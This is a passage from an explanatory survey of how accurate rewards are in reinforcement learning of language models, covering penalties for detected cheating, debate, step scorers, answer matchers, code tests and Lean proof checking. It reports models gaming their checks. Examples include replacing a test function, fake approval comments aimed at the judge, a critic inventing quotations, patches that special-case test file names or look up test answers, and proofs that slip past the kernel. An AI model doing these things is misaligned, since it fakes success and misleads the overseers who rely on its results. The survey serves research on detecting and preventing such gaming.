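When false alarms are as common as detections, an honest success receives no more reward on average than a blank answer. The problem is worse for hard tasks. If an honest attempt succeeds only 10% of the time, a penalty of 19 lowers its average reward to about −0.09 even with 1% false alarms, so the policy does better by not trying. At d = 0, the supervisor never applies the penalty, so its size makes no difference. Cotra was most concerned about these undetectable exploits.

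The critics made the point about false alarms in general terms, and added that supervisors may misjudge their own ability. In their example, a supervisor believes it catches half of one type of misdeed but really catches 5%. A penalty of 2 would seem more than sufficient, yet the exploit would still earn 0.85 on average. A supervisor can't count the misdeeds it misses, so it would probably need audits to discover its mistake.

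They also disputed Karnofsky's remark that "even a small increase in the odds" of catching deception could greatly reduce the returns to deception. The remark holds only if the penalty is already large. Raising the chance of detection from 5% to 10% cuts the exploit's average reward from 0.45 to −0.10 when the penalty is 10, but only from 0.90 to 0.80 when the penalty is 1.

GRPO creates a further difficulty because it divides each reward by the spread of its group. In a group of 16 responses where 15 earn 0 and one is an exploit, the exploit's advantage is +3.87 if it goes unnoticed and −3.87 if the supervisor catches it, whether the penalty is 1 or 1,000. In such a group, training reinforces the exploit on average whenever the supervisor catches it less than half the time. To use skewed reinforcement, a developer would have to leave out the division or preserve the size of the penalty in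 some other way.

Later experiments tested penalties on a case much like Karnofsky's. In *Steering RL Training*, a small language model, Qwen3-4B, solved programming problems, and a function, run_tests(), checked its solutions. The model could replace that function with its own. It hardly ever did so before training, but after training without any safeguard it passed with a fake test in 79% of cases. The researchers then added a penalty for detected cheating, equal to the reward for a correct solution. With a perfect detector, the cheating almost disappeared, and the model became better at honest programming than one trained with no loophole.

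With a detector that was right 90% of the time, one run in three still learned to cheat. A response that failed honestly earned 0.5 for correct formatting. A cheating response earned 0.5 when caught and 3.5 when missed, averaging 0.8, so cheating earned more than failing honestly. The formula above implies that raising the penalty from 3 to just over 3.33 would have made cheating earn less.

False alarms also caused harm. A language model used as the detector caught about 85% to 95% of the cheating but judged only about half of all responses correctly. Using it as a penalty still protected against cheating but significantly reduced the policy's programming ability. There were also signs that the policy could lower the chance of detection. In runs that ended in cheating, the detectors' accuracy fell by about 16 points, and in one of them the responses grew much longer, which made them harder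 for the detector to judge. There were too few runs to be sure that this was evasion.

Work from late 2026 also finds that penalties have to be large enough. *HACKTRACE* (2026) subtracts λ times a detector's score from a reward of 1 for passing the visible tests. At λ = 1 or below, a detected cheating response can still outscore an honest failure, and 30% to 39% cheating remained at λ = 1. In a larger model, λ = 10 reduced cheating from 95.9% of passing responses to 4.0%. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) finds that light, infrequent penalties fail to stop the cheating at all. It also warns that once the penalty dominates the reward, the policy may mainly learn to evade the detector.

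These results support Karnofsky's idea that imperfect detection can be enough, but the successful detectors caught most of the cheating. Skewed reinforcement is meant for misdeeds that supervisors rarely catch, where a penalty of the same size would do much less to offset the rewards for undetected misdeeds.

### What accurate rewards leave open

Karnofsky thought that perfectly accurate reinforcement could, in theory, remove one of the main dangers in Cotra's argument, since training would no longer reward AIs for deceiving people. He did not think it would remove the risk entirely. Rewards apply to what an AI does in training, and nobody knows how it will behave in situations it never met in training, such as a real opportunity to take control. An honest AI and one that is waiting for such an opportunity could earn identical rewards. He treated behavior in unfamiliar situations as a separate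 problem. One response is adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that provoke bad behavior and then penalize that behavior, though he feared that a capable AI might learn to tell these tests from real situations.

A small experiment shows that training with accurate verdicts can make a model cheat more, even on familiar tasks. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini programming problems in which one visible test was wrong. A program could pass that test only by treating its input as a special case. When the researchers told the model to pass the tests at any cost, 28% of its solutions did this. They kept only the honest solutions, checked them partly by hand, and trained the model to imitate them without the instruction. The model then cheated more on new problems of the same kind than it had before the training.

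The reasoning that accompanied the solutions probably explains this. Half of the reasoning passages mentioned the tests and about a third stated an intention to pass them, even though every final program was honest. Alex Turner, who mentored the project, sees this as support for the view that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and doesn't necessarily give a model the goal of getting more reward. On this view, Cotra's model might never pursue reward for its own sake. The critics similarly warned that large penalties may not deter an AI that doesn't care about reward. This view is not reassuring, because training could then strengthen bad habits that no check of the final answer would reveal.

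The experiment used only 146 examples and relied on imitation instead of reinforcement learning. The researchers say the effect is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today. Cheating rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1, which had cheated often to begin with. The drop in GPT-4.1 was smaller than when the instruction stayed in place during training. In the comments on the post, readers proposed training on the programs without the reasoning to test whether the reasoning caused the effect, and the researchers agreed that this would be valuable.

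## Giving the judge help, and scoring the steps

An evaluator who would miss a flaw may still recognize it when someone points it out. Researchers have used this to try to make rewards more accurate, through decomposition, critiques and debate. Decomposition and debate were on Karnofsky's list. All three methods each depend on an assumption about errors.

Decomposition, in which the evaluator judges a response one small part at a time, works if errors are local, meaning that every wrong response has at least one part that looks wrong on its own. An arithmetic mistake in a bridge design is local, but designing the bridge for the wrong river is not, because each calculation can still be correct.

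A critique is a written account of a response's flaws, usually by another model or another copy of the model that wrote the response. The evaluator can then confirm flaws instead of having to find them. This works if flaws are easier to find than to hide, and if the evaluator can tell real flaws from invented ones.

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training models by having them debate and rewarding the one that persuades the judge. This works if the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood, for instance because a false claim needs other false claims to support it and the opponent can attack the weakest one.

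### Critiques written by a model

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested critiques of summaries. They collected more than 6,000 questions about stories and articles, each asking for a summary of one aspect of the text. They then trained OpenAI language models on human-written answers and critiques. In one example, the answer to a question about a story's setting describes a medieval kingdom, and the critique points out that the kingdom is in a video game.

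People looking for flaws found about 50% more of them when they could read a model's critiques. The increase was also 50% for flaws that a person had planted in summaries to mislead readers. Larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticize, but their critiques improved enough to match. Even large models, however, seemed able to detect flaws that their critiques left out, and this gap didn't clearly shrink as the models grew.

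McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, turned to code and trained critics with RLHF. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the model's critique to a human one in 63% of cases, and the critics caught more bugs than paid reviewers did. The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless". But they sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist, which could mislead a reviewer. Teams of a person and a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones.

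Training a critic also requires a reward, which the critic can learn to game. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model that earned reward for matching the points in human critiques. When the reward counted only how many human points the model covered, it wrote far too many criticisms. A later version of the reward also took irrelevant points into account, but after long training the model repeated identical criticisms. Its reward for critiques rose while its reward for correct verdicts fell.

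### Debate in front of a judge

Early tests of debate gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. In the design described in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, the debaters have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and the judge has not. The debaters argue for different answers to a question about the story and can support their arguments with verified quotations. The usual comparison is "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong one the other half. A judge who guessed would be right 50% of the time in either case.

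Akbir Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debate beat consultancy in this design. A study led by Zachary Kenton the same year found smaller gains or none on mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge could see the whole problem. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that debate's advantage also shrinks when judges can read the story. So some of the early gains probably came from debaters quoting evidence the judge didn't have. Consultancy was also easy to beat because the adviser often had to defend an answer it would not have chosen.

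Elasky and colleagues removed both complications. In their test, a model solves a problem and defends its answer, a critic decides whether to agree, and a weaker model judges whether the answer is right. The judge sees the full problem. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. They scored the judge with macro-F1, which averages its performance on right and wrong answers, so a judge that approves everything scores poorly.

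| Task | Debaters | Judge | Change from consultancy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) |

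In the three pairings where debate helped, the false positive rate fell by 7 to 10 points and the false negative rate hardly changed. False positives are the right error to reduce if the verdict will be used as a reward.

Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge. These judges also did much less checking of their own once a critic had spoken, and summarized the critic's disagreement as if it were testimony. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), in a rewritten account from June, describes the condition differently, as a minimum level of capability in the judge. Five pairings are too few to settle which description is better. Rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single critique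 provided nearly all the benefit.

### Debate as the training reward

A judge that does well on a fixed set of answers may do worse when a policy is learning to persuade it. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that training debaters improved the judge's accuracy, where an earlier attempt had found no significant gain. But the researchers assigned the answers that the debaters argued for, so the experiments couldn't show whether debate teaches a model to find better answers.

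Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Their policy, a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, solved competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether the final answer was right and did not change during training. In the debate runs, the policy also played a critic that attacked the solution before the judge voted eight times. If six votes favored the solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used an answer key only to measure accuracy and to train one model for comparison.

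Without a critic, accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined while the reward kept rising. It peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 77.3% with the answer key, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The two-point gain is small and comes from few runs (three without a critic, four with one, and one with the answer key). It matters more that accuracy stayed near its peak under debate, because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so can't know when to stop training.

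Without a critic, the solver learned to write comments in the voice of the judge or of an opponent, as if someone had already approved the solution. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its responses did this. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Tricks like these also carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did, probably because the same trick works on every problem. Under debate, with a critic present, the solver still took shortcuts but didn't develop this habit.

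The critic's standard instructions were to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely did, because it earned reward only when the judge rejected the solution. Some of its objections were sound, but others were quibbles, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. The reward could also override bad instructions. When the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers, training brought its accuracy back to about the usual peak.

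In preliminary runs without a length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favored long arguments. The researchers solved this with limits of 50 to 150 words, but these limits also leave little room to explain a subtle error. They think models trained by debate will probably learn to fool the judge unless the rules restrict them.

A weaker judge made the problem worse. With the judge's reasoning turned off and its replies limited to fewer than 50 words, the critic invented quotations and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy nearly back to the level of debate with the normal judge. The solver can improve even when critiques are dishonest, as long as right answers still receive higher rewards than wrong ones on average.

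One experiment bears on the assumption that truth is easier to defend. The researchers held the solver fixed and used the answer key to train the critic. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when it was rewarded for giving the right verdict itself, but improved only slowly when it was rewarded for persuading the judge of that verdict. The judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its votes too noisy to learn from. In either case, a model that could recognize the truth had trouble getting the judge to accept it.

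Debate also slowed training and increased the compute it needed. The researchers cut each update to a quarter of its size to keep the two roles stable, and only about half of the training data went toward improving solutions.

Using a fixed critic would be cheaper than training one. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied this approach without training any model. For each of 28 questions, its researchers drew 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, which cost about $500 per question. They then simulated training pressure by picking the responses that did best with a weak judge. On programming problems, picking the solutions the judge rated highest lowered accuracy, and adding a critic reversed this. Also picking the most damaging critiques brought no clear further gain, which suggests that an untrained critic is enough. Replies from the solver helped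 on programming and puzzles but hurt on formal proofs.

Kenton and colleagues found the opposite in preliminary runs, where critics that didn't train alongside the solver worked no better than no critic. Their result is more relevant to training, because picking from 50 samples can only find tricks the model already produces fairly often, whereas reinforcement learning can make rare ones more common over many steps. All of this evidence comes from tasks with checkable answers, and debate might work less well on questions of judgment, where a plausible argument is harder to refute.

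### Scoring the answer or the steps

Decomposition has had less direct testing. Kenton's team tried a simple version with no critic, in which the solver had to present its solution as short numbered steps. The judge still gave one verdict on the whole solution. Accuracy peaked lower than with free-form solutions and then fell faster, perhaps because the format took effort away from the mathematics.

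A fuller version gives each step its own score. Scoring only the final answer is called outcome supervision, and scoring each step is called process supervision. Suppose a school buys 14 boxes of 6 pencils, gives away 20 pencils and divides the rest equally among 8 classes. Each class should get 8 pencils. A model writes this solution:

| Step as written | Correct result of that step | Step score |
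|---|---|---|
| 14 × 6 = 74 | 84 | 0 |
| 74 − 20 = 64 | 54 | 0 |
| 64 ÷ 8 = 8 | 8 | 1 |

The first step is 10 too low and the second is 10 too high, so the errors cancel and the answer is right. Outcome supervision gives the solution a 1, and training makes all three steps more likely, including the two mistakes. Process supervision rewards only the last step.

Jonathan Uesato and colleagues compared the two methods on grade-school mathematics in 2022. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) reports that the two methods led to similar final accuracy in that study, but that models trained with process supervision less often used wrong reasoning to reach right answers.

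Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison at OpenAI on harder problems and with far more human feedback. People labeled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake in each solution. The researchers used these labels to train a process reward model, which predicts the probability that each step is correct. They multiplied these probabilities to score a whole solution. For example, if the three pencil steps got 0.05, 0.10 and 0.95, the solution would score about 0.005.

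To save labor, the researchers mostly showed people solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current model, since each contained a mistake the model had missed. In a smaller experiment, choosing solutions in a similar way made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20% of the labels are wrong.

The process reward model then chose among many solutions to each of 500 test problems, and its choice was correct 78.2% of the time. On 234 questions from recent mathematics and science exams, it chose correctly 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote. The two reward models had been trained on different solutions, so the researchers also ran a smaller test in which only the type of label differed. The model trained on step labels again did better, at every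 amount of data tested.

In these tests, Lightman and colleagues used the scores only to choose among finished solutions and deliberately did not use them to train the model that wrote the solutions.

### Gaming the step scorers

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, using only a step scorer's scores as the reward. With a scorer called Skywork, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never passed about 4%.

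To find out what the policy had learned, Tiwari and colleagues reworded its solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average score was 0.246 before training, 0.641 after training and 0.472 after the rewording. Rewording removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. Tiwari and colleagues attribute the remaining 57% to the content of the solutions, but accuracy on the training problems stayed near zero, so that part of the gain did not reflect more correct answers either. Rewording solutions that no policy had optimized would have given little warning of this problem, because it usually changed the scores from two larger step scorers by less than 0.1.

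A scorer from the Qwen family failed more completely. The reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero, because the policy answered every problem with the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This scorer checks each step for mistakes and gives the whole solution the score of its worst step, so adding a step can never raise the score. The sentence contains no mistake, and checking steps one by one cannot detect that the solution is missing.

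The same Qwen scorer had resisted a deliberate attack, in which the researchers searched for strings of up to 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. Such a string raised the average Skywork score on new problems from 0.305 to 0.924 but did not work on Qwen. Resisting this kind of attack therefore did not guarantee that a scorer was safe to use in training. The policy was also a weak model facing very hard problems, so it had few chances to earn reward by solving them correctly.

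In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) used the same Qwen scorer on easier problems and multiplied its step scores to get the reward. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 31% of the grade-school problems in the GSM8K benchmark. A second copy of the same starting model, trained on answer checks instead, solved 71%. With 7 billion parameters the difference almost vanished, at 92.0% against 92.3%, so the damage depends heavily on the model being trained.

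A second scorer can help expose this kind of gaming. On a set of hard problems, the policy trained on step scores averaged 0.51 under the scorer used in training but only 0.03 under a different one.

Agrawal and colleagues propose using only the answer check in GRPO when a group contains both right and wrong answers. If all the answers are wrong, the answer check provides no training signal, so the step scores rank the attempts instead. At the start, the smaller model got every answer in the group wrong for 46% of the training problems. Each step gets credit for its own score plus those of all later steps, so scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 become 1.8, 0.9 and 0.1. Training then compares these totals with the group's average.

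This method raised GSM8K accuracy slightly, to 72%. The researchers report an average improvement of about 20% for the smaller model, but that figure is an average of relative gains. Average accuracy over six benchmarks rose by about three percentage points, from 24.8% to 27.8%, and most of the increase came from one benchmark.

Other researchers could not get step rewards to work. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) describes several ways of dividing solutions into steps and several ways of scoring them, including a judge model and fixed rules. None gave a useful signal for any of three model sizes on two datasets. The scores that seemed plausible were specific to one kind of task, so a rule for linear algebra did not help with logic.

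*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that a learned step scorer brings back the weakness that developers used automatic checks to avoid. It proposes that a program check each step against a declared type, for example that a step meant to return a number returns one. But a type check doesn't test whether the number is correct, so on its own it would pass both mistakes in the pencil solution.

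Another approach avoids step labels. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a verifier model reasons through a solution and predicts whether the final answer is right, and its reward depends only on whether that prediction is correct. Checking the steps carefully usually improves the prediction, so the verifier also gets better at checking steps. This relies on wrong steps leading to wrong answers. If the verifier found both mistakes in the pencil solution and therefore predicted that the answer was wrong, it would earn no reward, because the answer is right.

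## Rewards from answer keys, tests and proofs, from 2024

In August 2024, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy called the reward model behind RLHF "just a vibe check" (quoted in Willison, 2024). A program that plays a game can learn from actually winning, but Karpathy saw no equivalent for summarizing an article, telling a joke or rewriting Java code in Python. He wrote that nobody had convincingly shown reinforcement learning with actual rewards in an open domain at scale.

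Over the next five months, two projects tied rewards to actual results by using only tasks where a program can check the result. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, introduced the name RLVR. It kept the RLHF procedure but replaced the reward model with a function that returns 10 for a correct response and 0 for any other. Training used about 30,000 prompts of three kinds: grade-school math problems from GSM8K, competition math problems from MATH, and instructions with a constraint that a program can check, such as a required length.

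The gains were modest. The 8-billion-parameter model went from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K and from 42.0% to 43.7% on MATH. The 70-billion-parameter model gained less than a point on MATH and nothing on GSM8K, where it already scored 93.5%. When the researchers added a reward model's scores to the check, the results got worse and noisier. Training with the check still needed a penalty for drifting from the starting model. When the researchers loosened that penalty, the average score across all benchmarks usually fell, because the reward covered only a few skills.

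*DeepSeek-R1*, released in January 2025, applied the idea on a much larger scale. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained without the usual stage of imitating sample answers, using two equally weighted rewards: one for a correct result and one for putting its reasoning between set markers. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor.

DeepSeek's researchers said they avoided learned reward models on reasoning tasks because policies had exploited such models during large-scale training, and because retraining the models in response takes computing power and complicates the process. They saw this exploitation with a reward model for helpfulness, when the reward kept rising while the policy got worse at competitive programming. They therefore used preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training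 DeepSeek-R1.

This choice also determined what the model practiced. All 26,000 mathematics problems had a number, an expression or an equation as the answer, and the researchers left out proofs because they are hard to check. They also did little reinforcement learning on software engineering, where running the checks takes a long time.

A model can game these rewards by exploiting errors in the program that extracts the answer, in the tests or in the formal statement to be proved, and audits have found errors in all three. Some researchers concluded that such rewards were impossible to game. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) states that "The model cannot trick a compiler or a formal proof checker," which is nearly true of the compiler and the proof checker themselves.

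### Matching an answer to a key

A matcher first extracts the final answer from the response, for instance the contents of a box or the last number. It then removes characters such as spaces and dollar signs and compares the result with the answer key, perhaps as text, then as numbers, then as algebraic expressions.

A matcher that converts both answers to numbers accepts "0.5" for "1/2", which a plain text comparison rejects. But it may reject "45°" when the key is "π/4", because these are equal only if the question asks for an angle, and most matchers don't take the question as input. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found this error in practice.

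They tested three common matchers on a strong reasoning model's answers to problems from four mathematics training sets. GPT-4o decided whether each answer agreed with the key, and its decisions closely matched those of human annotators. Precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, was at least 0.99 for every matcher on every set. Recall, the share of correct answers that a matcher accepts, was lower:

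| Matcher | Recall, average of four mathematics sets | Recall, hardest mathematics set | Recall, general science |
|---|---|---|---|
| verl | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Hugging Face | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

The matchers rejected more correct answers from stronger models, which can solve problems with more complicated answers. Science answers vary even more in form, and the best matcher rejected 42% of the correct ones.

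Even when a matcher has good recall, many of the answers it rejects can be correct. If 80 of 100 answers are correct and recall is 0.90, the matcher rejects 8 correct answers along with the 20 wrong ones, so 29% of the rejected answers are correct. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected responses in which 38.5% were correct.

Many of these rejections have little to do with mathematics. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 correct answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop, so any rejection of a rewrite is a mistake. Four matcher configurations accepted 53.8%, 79.9%, 87.3% and 95.2% of the rewrites they were supposed to handle. Two of them were settings of the same library, yet they disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs. Spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures under the library's default setting. The configuration that accepted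 87.3% crashed on the rest but never judged a rewrite wrongly.

The configuration that accepted 95.2% of rewrites overall still rejected about a quarter of those that involved fractions and decimals, like "1/2" and "0.5". A developer can use Xin's percentages to find which forms of an answer a matcher will reject, but not to estimate the error rate in training, because a real policy doesn't produce all these rewrites equally often.

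Matchers occasionally accept wrong answers too. One of Xin's configurations treated two numbers as equal if they differed by no more than one part in 10,000. It rejected all off-by-one answers when the correct number was below 10,000 and accepted all of them when it was 10,000 or higher. For example, it would accept 10,001 for 10,000, which could matter a great deal in a counting problem.

An error in the key is harder to notice. Huang's team measured agreement with the key, so a wrong answer in the key would count as correct in their figures. Such errors can be common. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that found annotation errors in 62% of a sample of database-query problems.

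One remedy for false rejections is to have a language model recheck rejected answers. This raised recall by about three points in tests by Huang and colleagues, but the policy may learn to produce wrong answers that the language model accepts.

### Running code against tests

A verifier for code runs the program against its tests, usually with a time limit, and gives the reward only if the program passes every test. For a bug fix, the verifier applies the model's changes, called a patch, to a copy of the project. It then runs tests that failed because of the bug, often along with tests the project already passed.

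Competition websites often keep their tests private, so DeepSeek's researchers made their own for 7,655 programming problems. A language model wrote programs that generated inputs, including very large ones meant to make slow solutions run out of time. The researchers used correct submissions from past contestants to remove invalid tests, then selected tests that exposed flaws in incorrect submissions. The resulting tests cover mistakes that people have made before well, but they can miss new kinds of mistakes made by a policy.

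*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) describes an incorrect AI-written patch that passed the tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects. SymPy, a Python library for algebra, crashed when a user created a point with automatic evaluation turned off. The patch stopped the crash, but with evaluation off, SymPy no longer raised the error it should raise when a point has a complex coordinate. SWE-bench ran only the test files that had changed along with the official fix, and none of them checked this case.

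More tests find more such errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that expanded the tests of HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems, by a factor of 80. Measured success rates fell by as much as 28.9%. On another benchmark, though, only about half of the programs that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones turned out to be wrong on inspection.

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) measured how often Claude models could write patches that pass the tests without fixing the bug when asked to do so. Rajan gave the models 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that OpenAI selected for quality. In most runs, the model also saw the first 30 lines of the official fix. Rajan then ran each patch that passed the tests and the official fix on the same inputs and compared their behavior.

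| Model writing the patches | Tasks accepting a patch that behaves differently from the official fix | Tasks where the difference appears on a case the bug report describes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without the official fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The rate therefore depends on the attacker as well as on the tests. The last column is the stricter measure, because a patch can differ from the official fix on some unrelated input and still be a valid solution. Some patches were plainly written to cheat the tests. One changed the security settings of a database connection only for the exact file names used in the test.

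The first version of Rajan's audit, from June 2026, reported that a higher share of the tasks, 28.6%, accepted an incorrect patch, and Gupta and Joshi cite it as 28.5%. Rajan later found that in three of the 14 tasks behind this number, the only patch that passed was the official fix, which the attacking model had written despite being asked for a wrong patch. Without these three tasks, the rate is 22.4%.

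To see how often wrong patches pass the tests in ordinary use, rather than when a model tries to cheat, Rajan examined training data for SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model. Its developers had kept only attempts that passed the tests. Of the 873 patches Rajan checked, 19.4% behaved differently from the official fix on a case the task described. A model reviewed these differences, judged most of them harmless, and classified 6.9% of the 873 patches as wrong. The rate was 5.4% for R2E-Gym, a second training set, and 2.3% for a collection from Nvidia.

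The wrong patches include one that stops a login service from checking signatures and one that recognizes the test's random numbers and looks up the answers in a table. No person labeled the cases, and a second reviewing model marked more of the patches as wrong, so the true rate of wrong patches in SWE-agent-LM-32B's data may be nearer 10%.

### Why matchers reject and tests accept

The two kinds of verifier have opposite defaults. A matcher rejects an answer unless it satisfies one of the matcher's rules. Each rule that the developer adds, such as treating fractions and decimals as equal, allows the matcher to accept another group of correct answers, but it still rejects correct answers in forms that nobody anticipated. It accepts a wrong answer only if that answer happens to satisfy a rule, which is rare when the rules are mathematically sound.

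A test suite accepts any program that passes all its tests, even if the program contains mistakes that no test triggers. A program can behave in far more ways than anyone can test, so a suite that covers few of those behaviors can miss many errors.

The defaults make one kind of error more likely but don't exclude the other. Xin's loose tolerance made a matcher accept wrong answers. Tests can also be too strict, such as when they require a detail the task never mentions. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks, which found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. When Rajan had a language model write more tests to block the bad patches, 61.9% of the tests with a clear result rejected the official fix. Adding tests carelessly can therefore replace false positives with false negatives.

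### Checking a formal proof

A formal proof is written in a language precise enough for a computer to check every step. In the widely used system Lean, someone translates the problem into a formal statement. A person or model then writes a proof, usually with tactics, which are commands such as "simplify" or "use induction". Lean expands these commands into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks that they follow the rules of logic and establish the statement. The kernel rejects the proof if any step is invalid, and a developer can turn the result into a reward of 1 or 0.

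This check covers every case, whereas tests cover only a sample. But Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman stress in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) that the kernel certifies only the formal statement. If that statement mistranslates the original problem, a valid proof of the wrong theorem can still earn a reward.

Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved a Lean version of Problem 124 in a collection of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A mistake in the translation had made the Lean version weaker than the problem Erdős intended, and people noticed only when Aristotle found a trivial proof.

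Small details can have the same effect. In Lean's natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), 2 − 3 equals 0, because there are no negative numbers, and dividing by zero also gives 0. A formula copied from a textbook may therefore mean something different in Lean. Contradictory assumptions are worse, because anything can be proved from them. An earlier version of a CombiBench benchmark problem assumed that a sequence had no period smaller than a given number, but under the definition used, every sequence had a period of 0. No sequence could satisfy the assumption, so the theorem was trivial to prove.

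Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on five Lean benchmarks in 13 versions, with about 10,000 problems. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, many of which are false alarms or repeats of problems that appear in several versions. In 398 cases, the checks proved that something was wrong, for example by finding a counterexample. Just over half of the proven cases were in ProverBench, mostly because of axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. If a problem's statement is an axiom, a model can "prove" it by citing it. The audit doesn't give an overall error rate, because the checks can't determine whether a Lean statement matches the original problem written in words.

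Language models can help with that comparison, but they aren't reliable enough to do it alone. On a set of 92 problems, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the known mismatches, but only about a quarter of the mismatches it reported were real.

Errors in formal statements can cause both false positives and false negatives. Two theorem-proving models solved none of 20 problems whose statements were impossible to prove as written. After Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected the statements, one model solved three and the other solved two. But repairing overly weak statements in the ProofNet benchmark lowered the scores of the models tested. Gupta and Joshi also cite a system that translates ordinary answers into formal statements and then tries to prove them. Its precision was 84.5%, so roughly one in six of the answers it approved was wrong.

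A model may also find a way around the kernel. A bug in a search command, fixed in Lean 4.20.0, could make Lean report success even though the kernel had never checked the finished theorem. At least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug. Rajan found a similar weakness in a Terminal-Bench 4.1 benchmark task, which accepted a Lean proof even though a custom tactic had turned off the kernel's check. The Lean community has released a stricter checker called comparator, which limits the axioms a proof may use and forbids some risky commands. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend the strictest available checks for any reward based on Lean, because they expect models trained by reinforcement learning to exploit any remaining loopholes.

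### Machine-checked results of 2026

Proof checking is especially useful when the proof is long but the statement is short and well understood. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture and a version for the proof checker Lean. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each rule links two unknowns, so choosing a value for one determines the other. The conjecture is that distinguishing puzzles where almost all the rules can be satisfied at once from those where almost none can is NP-hard, meaning no fast method exists unless many other famously hard problems also have one.

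The computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that, for many optimization problems, the result rules out fast methods that do even slightly better than the standard approximations. Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent years on the conjecture, said a construction in the proof was completely new. Mathematicians can know that the formal theorem is true without following that construction, but they still have to confirm that the theorem expresses the conjecture, which is a much smaller job.

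Software has no equally standard statement to prove, so someone must decide which properties matter. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Claude sometimes had to fix bugs first, because a property can't be proved if the code lacks it. Earlier work of this kind was slow. People needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of an operating system.

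For one library used with RISC-V processors, the proofs guarantee that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The proofs don't cover multithreaded programs.

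## What a verifier's errors do to training

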